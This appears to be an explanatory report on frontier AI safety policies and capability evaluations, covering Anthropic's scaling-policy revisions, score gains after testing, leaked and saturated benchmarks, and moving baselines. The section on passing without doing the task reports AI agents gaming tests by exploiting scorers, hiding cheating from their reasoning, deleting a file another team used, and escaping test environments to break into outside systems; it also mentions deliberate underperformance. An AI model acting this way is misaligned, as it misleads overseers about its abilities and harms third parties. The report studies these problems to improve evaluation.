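Anthropic's current policy has no general rule that a threshold counts as crossed when the company cannot rule it out. The threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings comes close, because it applies once serious sabotage is "plausible". The threshold for automated research, however, counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it has been. This shifts the burden of proof, because under version 2.2 doubt about a model's research ability was enough to require action. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out the lower of its two research thresholds was "becoming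 increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It still decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed that threshold, though it published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Version 3.0 replaced the policy two weeks later.

### The dispute over version 3.0

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. Version 2.2 still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of what others do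 from what it thinks every developer should do. It plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and publish a risk report every three to six months. The stricter safeguards for more capable models are largely recommendations for all developers, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic still makes some binding promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clearly leads the field, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make the same argument strongly, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. "Highly capable" means past the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic rewrote in version 3.0 and revised in versions 3.1 and 3.4. The same threshold determines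 when a heavily redacted risk report must have outside review, so a small change in its wording can remove several obligations at once.

Critics, including the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, object that Anthropic dropped its commitments as they began to constrain it. The dates partly support this. Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in the same update that disclosed a failure to apply it. It excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in May 2025, the month it first had to meet that standard. (Google DeepMind, by contrast, added protection against insiders to its security standard for misuse in April 2026, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.) Anthropic also turned its policy's most demanding promises into recommendations soon after it had found it hard to show that its models were below the research threshold.

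However, Anthropic kept one important commitment that did constrain it. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed better filters for dangerous content, and it activated the safeguards without proof that Claude Opus 4 needed them. It reports that the cost was reasonable. Anthropic explains version 3.0 by saying that the next levels would be different, because they might require protection against the most capable state hackers. RAND, a research institute, has called such protection "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that compliance was easy, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose. It also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced.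 It conceded that this had not yet happened.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave a personal defense of the move away from "hard commitments" in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expecting complaints about it. He answered that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that readers could easily have taken the policy as more binding than it was.

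Karnofsky is right about the power to revise, but this answers only the charge of breaking a promise. Critics also question whether a threshold can restrain a company that is free to change it, and he largely concedes this. Anthropic's argument about competitors is stronger. It justifies refusing to pause alone when a pause would not reduce the total risk. But Anthropic changed its thresholds as well as its response when a model crosses them, and the argument does not explain why a company should find it harder to decide whether a model has crossed one.

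Anthropic has since paused releases, though no rule plainly obliged it to. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety and security measures could keep up. Version 3.1 of its policy had stated that Anthropic could pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate. The decision counts against the suspicion that Anthropic gave up its old promise so that it would never have to stop. But outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the policy, and they cannot use it to predict the next one. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

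## How much can a model's score rise after it has been tested?

A developer knows to hold a model back only if tests show what the model can do. The results depend on the prompts, tools and spending limits that testers choose, and later users may choose ones that draw out more of the model's abilities. A model that scored safely below a threshold may therefore cross it after release, even though its developer has changed nothing.

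### Five ways to raise a score

Users can start by improving the prompt, for example by putting a few solved examples before the question or asking the model to reason step by step. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far, so the model can use the steps it has already written to work out the next ones.

They can also connect the model to tools through agent software, called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model a task, carries out the action the model requests (such as running a program), returns the result and asks for the next action. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Switching only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

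A more specialized scaffold does not always raise a model's score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's general-purpose scaffolds with the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. Neither company's agent did significantly better on METR's tasks. A poor scaffold can make a model score far below its ability, but once testers have a competent one, refining it may add little.

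A third method is to let the model try again. If a model has a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are less independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would mainly help with the mixed group. Someone must also recognize the successful attempt, which is much easier for a cyberattack than for a biological procedure.

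Users can also let each attempt run longer, so that the model has time to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes. Testers usually limit the length of each attempt, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

Finally, anyone with access to the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. In one method, a model writes coding puzzles and solutions, a program checks the solutions, and the model then trains on the ones that work.

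### Compute-equivalent gain

These methods improve different tests by different amounts, which makes them hard to compare. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted the improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a method raises a model's test score from 40 to 55. The gain is the estimated computing power needed to train a model that scores 55 without the method, divided by the computing power actually used in training. If the model would have needed five times as much, the gain is 5×.

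The researchers ran no experiments of their own and worked from published results:

| Technique | Gain | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9× on many tests | About 10 times as much per answer |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20× on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% of training, once |
| Generating 100 answers and submitting the one a trained checker rates highest | More than 26× on a mathematics test | About 200 times as much per answer, plus 0.05% of training |
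| Fine-tuning on self-written coding puzzles | More than 22× on a coding test | About 0.04% of training, once |

Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than 5×, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent of the original training.

The individual figures are rough. A high gain may mean only that extra training compute does little for that test, and researchers tend to publish the comparisons that make their technique look good. The gain also depends heavily on the task. Fine-tuning one model on cleaned scientific text improved its scores as much as using about 5× the training compute would have on general science tests, and more than 67× on mathematics. A developer that bases its safety margin on ordinary benchmarks could therefore badly misjudge the margin it needs for the dangerous ability it is worried about.

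Later work has added a large gain to the list. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* asks how much more training compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. On three science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models gained on the order of 10×. A developer that had based its margin on the techniques in the 2023 survey would not have allowed for this one. (Epoch AI has also measured compute-equivalent gains by experiment in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, but for training algorithms and at a fixed prediction error.)

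### Larger token budgets

Much of the newest evidence concerns how long testers let a model work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with far more tokens than a single answer required. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. When a run grew too long for a model to process at once, the model summarized the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, and on most tests a run succeeded if any of them was right. In half the runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

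| Test | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (varied tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
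| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. On HealthBench, a budget about 600 times as large made almost no difference. The small gains on the two software tests are less informative, because their usual limits were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two tests by about 25 percent.

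Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 points without it. A hacker trying out an attack would get this kind of feedback, though an exam candidate normally would not.

Larger token budgets have the clearest implications for safety thresholds in cyber tasks. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time at 2 million tokens and might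 reach 30 percent at 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so if the safety threshold were 20 percent, the model would cross it at around 14 million tokens.

Such budgets are affordable. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. Using a model for a long software project costs more, but still little compared with the human labor it replaces. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, where models rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code, one run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Many other software tests cap spending at $1 to $10 per task.

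Some evidence suggests that a larger token budget doesn't always raise a score much. METR raised the budget for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and its preliminary result barely changed. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, argues that returns diminish and performance eventually plateaus. AISI's results also show diminishing returns, since each equal gain in success takes twice as many tokens as the last. But they don't show a plateau on its short cyber tasks, where all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens.

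Small token budgets can also make progress look slower than it is. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Longer tasks take more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first. At an 80 percent success rate on AISI's cyber tasks, the best models' horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in the set AISI described in May 2026 took 12 hours.

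The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the corresponding doubling times as 67 to 91 days with the smaller budget and 40 to 50 days with the larger one. A developer that tested only with the smaller budget would expect models to reach a 14-hour horizon in six to eight months, even though a user willing to spend more could already reach it.

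### How large a margin needs to be

Suppose a developer releases a model with one-sixth of the effective compute it considers dangerous, the margin Anthropic dropped in 2024. Users then find one technique that raises effective compute 5× and another that raises it 3×. Neither alone brings the model to the dangerous level, but if their effects multiply, the total gain is 15×, which puts the model at two and a half times that level.

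Davidson and colleagues suspect that techniques for the same task overlap and that their combined gain is therefore much lower than the product of their separate gains, though they had too little data to check. Even so, once users have the 5× technique, the other needs to multiply the gain by only 1.2 to reach the line.

As a general rule, the margin must exceed the gains a developer expects while the model is in use plus the measurement error. When all of these are multiples, adding them on a logarithmic scale means multiplying them:

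margin > expected gain × measurement error

Published time horizons give a sense of the sizes involved. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is 2.2 times the estimate. Now suppose a developer considers a 40-hour horizon dangerous and tests with 2.5 million tokens. If it allows 7× for users with larger budgets, as in AISI's cyber results, and 2.2× for error, it needs a margin of about 15× and should act at 2.6 hours. (The two figures come from different tests with different success rates, so this only illustrates the method.)

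If the developer tests with 50 million tokens instead, it can drop the 7× adjustment and wait until the measured horizon reaches about 18 hours, or less if it allows for future techniques. But it then needs tests that can measure horizons that long, and METR warns that its own results are unreliable above 16 hours.

A developer can allow for later gains by setting a low pass mark. In 2023, according to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 percent of attempts, and a warning threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. A model could therefore trigger the warning while failing most of its attempts.

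The expected gain depends on how long the model stays in use. If new techniques add 2× a year, the developer needs to allow for 1.4× over six months and 32× over five years. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can retest it with the latest techniques and restrict access if the result is worrying, so the margin has to last only until it has retested and acted on the result. Davidson and colleagues add that developers could monitor how customers use a model and block risky enhancements, which would reduce the margin they need.

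None of this works once people can download the weights. They can fine-tune the model and run it on any budget for as long as they like, and the developer cannot withdraw it. No fixed margin is then large enough unless the total possible gain has a ceiling, and Davidson and colleagues left open whether there is one. Theft of a closed model's weights creates the same problem.

Open models are already capable enough for score increases after testing to matter. Crosley's personal blog post *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports that one open-weight model had completed an AISI cyberattack simulation by July 2026. It also gives an estimated cost of $46 for a 100-million-token run with the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

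### Inflation, or a correction?

A higher score from better elicitation is usually not inflated. If a student has ten minutes for a one-hour exam and later does better with the full hour, the first mark was too low. Similarly, a model that fails a task with 2 million tokens but solves it with 50 million already had the ability when testers stopped it at 2 million.

Testers who adjust a scaffold until it does well on one particular set of questions are coaching the model, and the gain may disappear on fresh questions. METR guards against this by choosing its scaffold on a small set of development tasks and measuring on a separate, larger set. Fine-tuning can raise a score by giving a model knowledge or skills it did not have, so the earlier score may have been accurate for the original model. But if a safety threshold concerns what people could do with a model after release, testers should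 count any improvement that users can make cheaply.

Comparing models also requires different tests from checking them against a risk threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) asks for both consistent testing across models and proper elicitation of each one, but these goals can conflict because the same prompt and scaffold may suit one model much better than another. For a safety decision, each model's best result matters more than consistency. METR (2026) describes ability as a curve of score against spending. If developers published that curve, readers could compare models at the same cost and see what a well-funded attacker might achieve.

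When an earlier score turns out to be too low, the decision that rested on it may be wrong too. With a danger line at 20 percent, a developer would clear the model in AISI's example at 2 million tokens and flag the same model at 50 million. Benchmark organizations revise old results. After a major scaffold upgrade in February 2026, Epoch AI retested key models and found significantly higher scores, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now shows only results from the new version by default. A developer that finds a safety test score was too low has to correct it and may also need to add safeguards to a model that people have been using for months.

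Old results are often hard to reinterpret without running the test again. One of AISI's simulations is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none could. *How good is Mythos?* notes that most older results on this simulation used fewer attempts or tokens and are not comparable with newer ones. A model may also underperform on purpose, though METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) judged this unlikely for GPT-5, based partly on an AI's review of the model's reasoning.

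Developers can't retest every old model each time someone invents a better prompt. They should start with models whose scores were just below a threshold and still rising when the testing budget ran out, especially if the weights are public. Retesting is less urgent for a model whose score leveled off well below the threshold, although a new scaffold or fine-tuning method could still change the result. A developer that recorded only the final score can't tell these cases apart without repeating the test.

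## How far do leaked, exhausted and cheated tests distort scores?

A model looks more capable than it is when test answers have leaked or when it tricks the scoring program, and less capable when elicitation is weak. A test can also become so easy that stronger models no longer score noticeably higher. These faults need different checks, and they do not all push a safety decision in the same direction.

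### Answers in the training data

Developers train language models on public text and code, which often include test questions and their answers. SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed to this contamination because its 500 problems come from public Python projects, where anyone can read both the bug report and the programmers' fix. OpenAI created this version of the test in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

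OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company found the leak. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting with a specific name that the problem did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the software's history. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced original fixes or exact wording for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

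This method proves that a model has seen a problem but doesn't measure how much that raised its score. A model may also benefit from having seen an answer it can't recite.

A twin test measures the effect more directly. Researchers write new questions that match the old ones in subject and difficulty, then compare a model's scores on the two sets, much as Koretz compared a high-stakes test with an audit test. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the public set GSM8k. Accuracy dropped by up to 8 percent on the new problems, but many of the strongest models of the time showed little sign of inflation.

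A twin test has to be large to detect a gap of that size. If a model's true success rate is 80 percent on both sets, chance alone can produce a gap of 3.5 percentage points with 1,000 questions in each set, and 11 points with 100. Tests of dangerous abilities often have far fewer than 100 questions.

Another fault in SWE-bench Verified made scores too low. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its older model o3 had often failed, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems. Most of these had scoring programs that rejected correct fixes, for instance because a fix did not use a function name that the problem never mentioned. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6 percent. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since scored 93.9 percent, so it must have passed at least about 50 of them. It may have seen the original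 fixes or guessed correctly what the scoring programs required.

Such faults can decide a result near a threshold. Anthropic used 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified to check whether a model could do programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours, with a pass mark of 50 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model solved 21.24 problems on average, just below the mark of 22.5. If it remembered some of the fixes, its true score was lower. If the scoring programs rejected two correct fixes per run, it should have passed. (Nothing depended on the result this time, because Anthropic had already met the requirements for that level.)

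Contamination by itself leads to false alarms on a test of dangerous capabilities, except when the answer to a question is itself dangerous. A model that has memorized a working weapons procedure can pass it on, even if it could not have worked the procedure out.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding test. The same questioning method found some leaks there, but they were rarer, and no model recited a complete fix. Test authors can make leaks less likely by putting their files behind a password or adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the files and remove them from their training data. Anthropic says such cleaning is "not an exact science". Its Claude Opus 4.6 model scored 99.79 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition, and the company suspects that contamination may have inflated the result.

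### When the test runs out

A score near 100 percent says little about how capable a model is, even if no answers have leaked. Suppose a model improves enough to triple its odds of getting each question right:

| Score before | Score after | Extra correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 |

The same improvement that is obvious in the middle of the scale adds less than one correct answer at the top, where a single error in the answer key would hide it. In a common statistical model of tests, the information each question gives about ability is p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This equals 0.25 when p is 50 percent and 0.0099 when p is 99 percent, so a test would need about 25 times as many questions at 99 percent to measure ability as precisely as at 50 percent.

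For several years, developers implicitly relied on low test scores to show that their models were safe. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from early 2025, describes how quickly this argument was weakening. LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 percent on the test's questions about correcting laboratory instructions, where human experts scored 79 percent. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, predicted that such "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

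He was about right. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had outgrown most of its automated danger tests:

| Area | Some of the automated results | What Anthropic relied on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Passed the lower mark on all six short computing tasks for the first time; scored 60% on creative questions where biology PhDs scored 14% | Trials with human participants and probing by experts |
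| Cyberattacks | Solved about 100% of Cybench tasks within 30 attempts; 66% of CyberGym on the first attempt | Its policy had no formal threshold |
| AI research | Made a program 427 times as fast, where 300 times represented 40 hours of expert work | A survey of 16 employees |

Anthropic wrote that its automated biology tests for the higher weapons threshold "no longer provide meaningful signal for rule-out", and it decided to drop one set of AI research tests for the same reason. It also called all its cyber tests saturated, although the score on CyberGym was only 66 percent. Internal testing had found abilities that the cyber tests didn't capture, so those tests may have been too narrow as well as too easy.

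The replacement evidence was slower to gather and harder to compare. In one trial, biology experts wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of 18. Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning. After further analysis and expert advice, it lowered the limit to 1.8, so a model now has to help much more before the result counts as a warning. Participants who used Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, above both limits. Those who used the previous model averaged 5.6, not far above the old limit, but they had four days instead of three, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the model.

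The survey on AI research was even weaker. Sixteen employees judged whether the model, given better tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with the last two groups and found that all five people had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could meet the threshold. The company describes no follow-up with the other eleven, and rechecking only the positive answers can only lower their count. METR notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's conclusion about risk rested primarily on this survey. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its system for deciding had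 "broken down".

METR was also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. In January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks (METR, 2026), but by its February progress report it already considered that set nearly saturated (METR, 2026). In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's estimate as at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55, and reports that METR considered this the limit of what its existing tasks could measure. Only five of the set's 228 tasks take a person that long. If the result depended on those five alone, one more success would raise the success rate by 20 percentage points.

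Small decisions in the analysis also matter more near the top of the scale. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, its estimates of recent models' horizons fell by up to 20 percent, while those for earlier models changed less.

When a test is saturated, a developer can miss a danger if it takes a flat score to mean that a new model is no more capable than the last one. If the developer assumes that a model has crossed the threshold whenever it is in doubt, as Anthropic did in its zone of ambiguity, a false alarm is the more likely error. Testers can detect saturation by checking whether models of clearly different ability get similar scores, and how many questions are hard enough to measure ability at the threshold. They then need harder questions and a method for linking the new scores to the old ones.

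### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also earn points by exploiting the scoring or breaking the rules, for example by finding the file that contains the answer, which researchers often call reward hacking. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often this happens in ordinary office and programming work. Gray Swan reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as 62.8 percent. In one case, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

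Cheating at those rates on a capability test could raise an agent's score by at most 0.8 percentage points in the first case and 62.8 in the second. But the rate on one test doesn't predict the rate on another. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a cheating rate of 12.6 percent on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, between the rates of the company's two previous models. On METR's tasks, the same model cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software.

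METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it counted those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond reliable measurement |

With a danger line at 40 hours, the model would pass under the usual rule but be flagged under the other two. METR did not trust any of the three figures. It concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based partly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI progress. That conclusion is plausible, but it relies partly on information from OpenAI, whose account the test should have checked.

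A larger study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and audited every run. On average, the models passed 41.5 percent of tasks but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. At those rates, 1,000 runs would include 261 passes without cheating, 154 passes with cheating and 585 failures. If testers discard the 154, the score is 261 out of 846, or 30.9 percent. Whether the average clears a 30 percent threshold therefore depends on whether testers count passes with cheating as failures.

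Counting cheated passes as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. But counting them as failures assumes that it couldn't have done the work, when it may have cheated only because that was easier. Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is hard. When METR discarded them, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

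Testers can avoid this guesswork by closing the loophole and running the task again. Anthropic did this with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after a better check flagged 11 of Claude Opus 4.6's answers as unintended solutions. With the leaked pages blocked, the model got 8 of the 11 right. Its overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent, so cheating had made little difference to this score.

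Undetected cheating leads to false alarms on a danger test. Counting every cheated run as a failure can have the opposite effect and hide real ability, especially in hacking, where these runs can be some of the best evidence because breaking into the scoring system takes some of the skills the test is supposed to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model that was given a task made impossible by a setup error, and that wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a cyber test.

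Detecting cheating takes a close reading of what the agent did. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked about it, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore uses another model to search the records and has people review them before it publishes capability results, but it warns that the search may still miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable shortcuts in programming tasks so that a program can count how often agents take them. This is more reliable for the planted shortcuts, but it doesn't detect shortcuts that nobody thought to plant.

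Weaker audits may miss most cheating. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 percent of passes, while an earlier study found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. Differences in the tasks or models may explain part of the gap. Anthropic published no cheating audit with its near-perfect Cybench score for Opus 4.6.

The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more under the instructions, which could be chance, because each model attempted the 23 tasks only once per version of the prompt.

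### Should the questions stay secret?

Private questions protect best against contamination. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and OpenAI now favors tests that experts write privately. Developers can still train on a test's public questions. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, but the ARC Prize Foundation scored the model on private ones.

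However, only the owner of a secret test, or someone the owner trusts, can check it for mistakes. A developer that disagrees with a danger score can't examine the questions behind it. OpenAI needed at least six engineers per problem to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified, even though it had created the test and experts had already screened every problem. Anyone could have done the same audit because the problems were public.

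Tests also become less secret with use. Pupils in England leave the National Reference Test without the paper, but testing a closed AI model usually means sending every question to the developer's servers. METR uses outside providers for open models only if those providers keep no data. With closed models, testers need a similar promise from the developer, which has an interest in the result. Secrecy also doesn't prevent saturation or stop an agent from looking for the answers itself.

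A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample of questions, let an independent auditor inspect the rest, and release the old questions once new ones replace them. Outsiders could then find errors, though only after the scores had influenced decisions. This would not work for the most sensitive subjects, where the questions could help an attacker. The US nuclear security agency tests Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks and gives Anthropic only high-level results and guidance, so even Anthropic probably cannot check those questions for mistakes.

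## What happens when a threshold's baseline moves?

A test without leaks or cheating can still mislead if its threshold is a comparison with something that changes. A safety policy may compare a model's help with that of a search engine, this year's AI progress with last year's, or a model's dangers with those of competing models. If the search engine improves, progress speeds up or the competing models catch up, the same threshold marks a different level of danger.

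### What a base year protects

A statistics office measures inflation by comparing prices with those in a base year. If prices rise 5 percent a year, a comparison with the previous year always gives 5 percent, but a comparison with the base year gives 63 percent after ten years. A capability threshold tied to a base year likewise captures the total of small increases that year-to-year comparisons could miss.

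Suppose that, of 100 novices attempting a dangerous laboratory task, the following numbers succeed:

| Tools | Novices who succeed | How many times as many succeed with the new model (24) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools from 2021 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Last year's best model | 20 | 1.2 |

A developer that considers a doubling dangerous would flag the new model against either base year and clear it against last year's model.

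Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which covers work that would otherwise require a leading specialist, now has a base year. In a footnote, Anthropic defines "otherwise" as, for example, a world with "the best AI models as of 2023". Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which had no such date, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers. A company could have argued that a new model gave no significant help because a rival's model already gave as much help.

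Besides its 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a 2024 baseline for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a skilled mid-career engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. One way to reach the Critical level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

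Google DeepMind's framework compares AI progress with historical rates, a phrase that doesn't specify which years count. Suppose progress runs at a rate of 1 for four years and 2 in the fifth. If the baseline includes the fifth year, the average rises from 1 to 1.2, and the rate needed for a doubling rises from 2 to 2.4.

A frozen base year gets harder to test against over time. A statistics office has trouble pricing a 2023 phone that shops no longer sell, and AI testers have similar trouble recreating the tools of 2021 or 2023. Developers withdraw old models, search engines now answer questions with AI, and many volunteers have spent years learning with chatbots. Testers could save old models and copies of old web pages, or reuse the results of an earlier control group. But that group may differ from today's volunteers in ways unrelated to the tools.

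A threshold's meaning can also change while its number stays the same. In its proposals for regulation, Anthropic (2026) recommends covering developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, if their revenue or research spending also exceeds a certain amount. It concedes that dangerous models may need less computing power over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today will take only a ninth as many in two years, well below the threshold.

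### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI at least doubles the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic illustrates doubling with an example. In a normal year, a developer might use three times as much computing power and make its algorithms three times as efficient, which Anthropic calls a 9× effective scale-up. Doubling the rate of progress fits two normal years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81×. In general, progress at *r* times the normal rate gives a yearly scale-up of 9 to the power *r*.

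This is a higher bar than doubling what researchers produce. Suppose AI tools double the rate of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms become 9× as efficient in a year instead of 3×, while computing power still grows 3×. The total is 27×, or 1.5 times the normal rate. To reach 81× without faster growth in computing power, algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast as normal.

Under version 3.1, Anthropic compared progress only with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. In July 2026 it added a second comparison, with the fastest progress it had observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Progress must now be double both. If the fastest such year brought 9×, the two versions give these results:

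| Case | Scale-up expected without AI | Actual scale-up | Doubled under version 3.1? | Doubled since July? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles normal progress | 9× | 81× | Yes | Yes |
| AI offsets a slowdown | 3× | 9× | Yes | No |
| Most of the gain comes from extra computing power | 27× | 81× | No | No |

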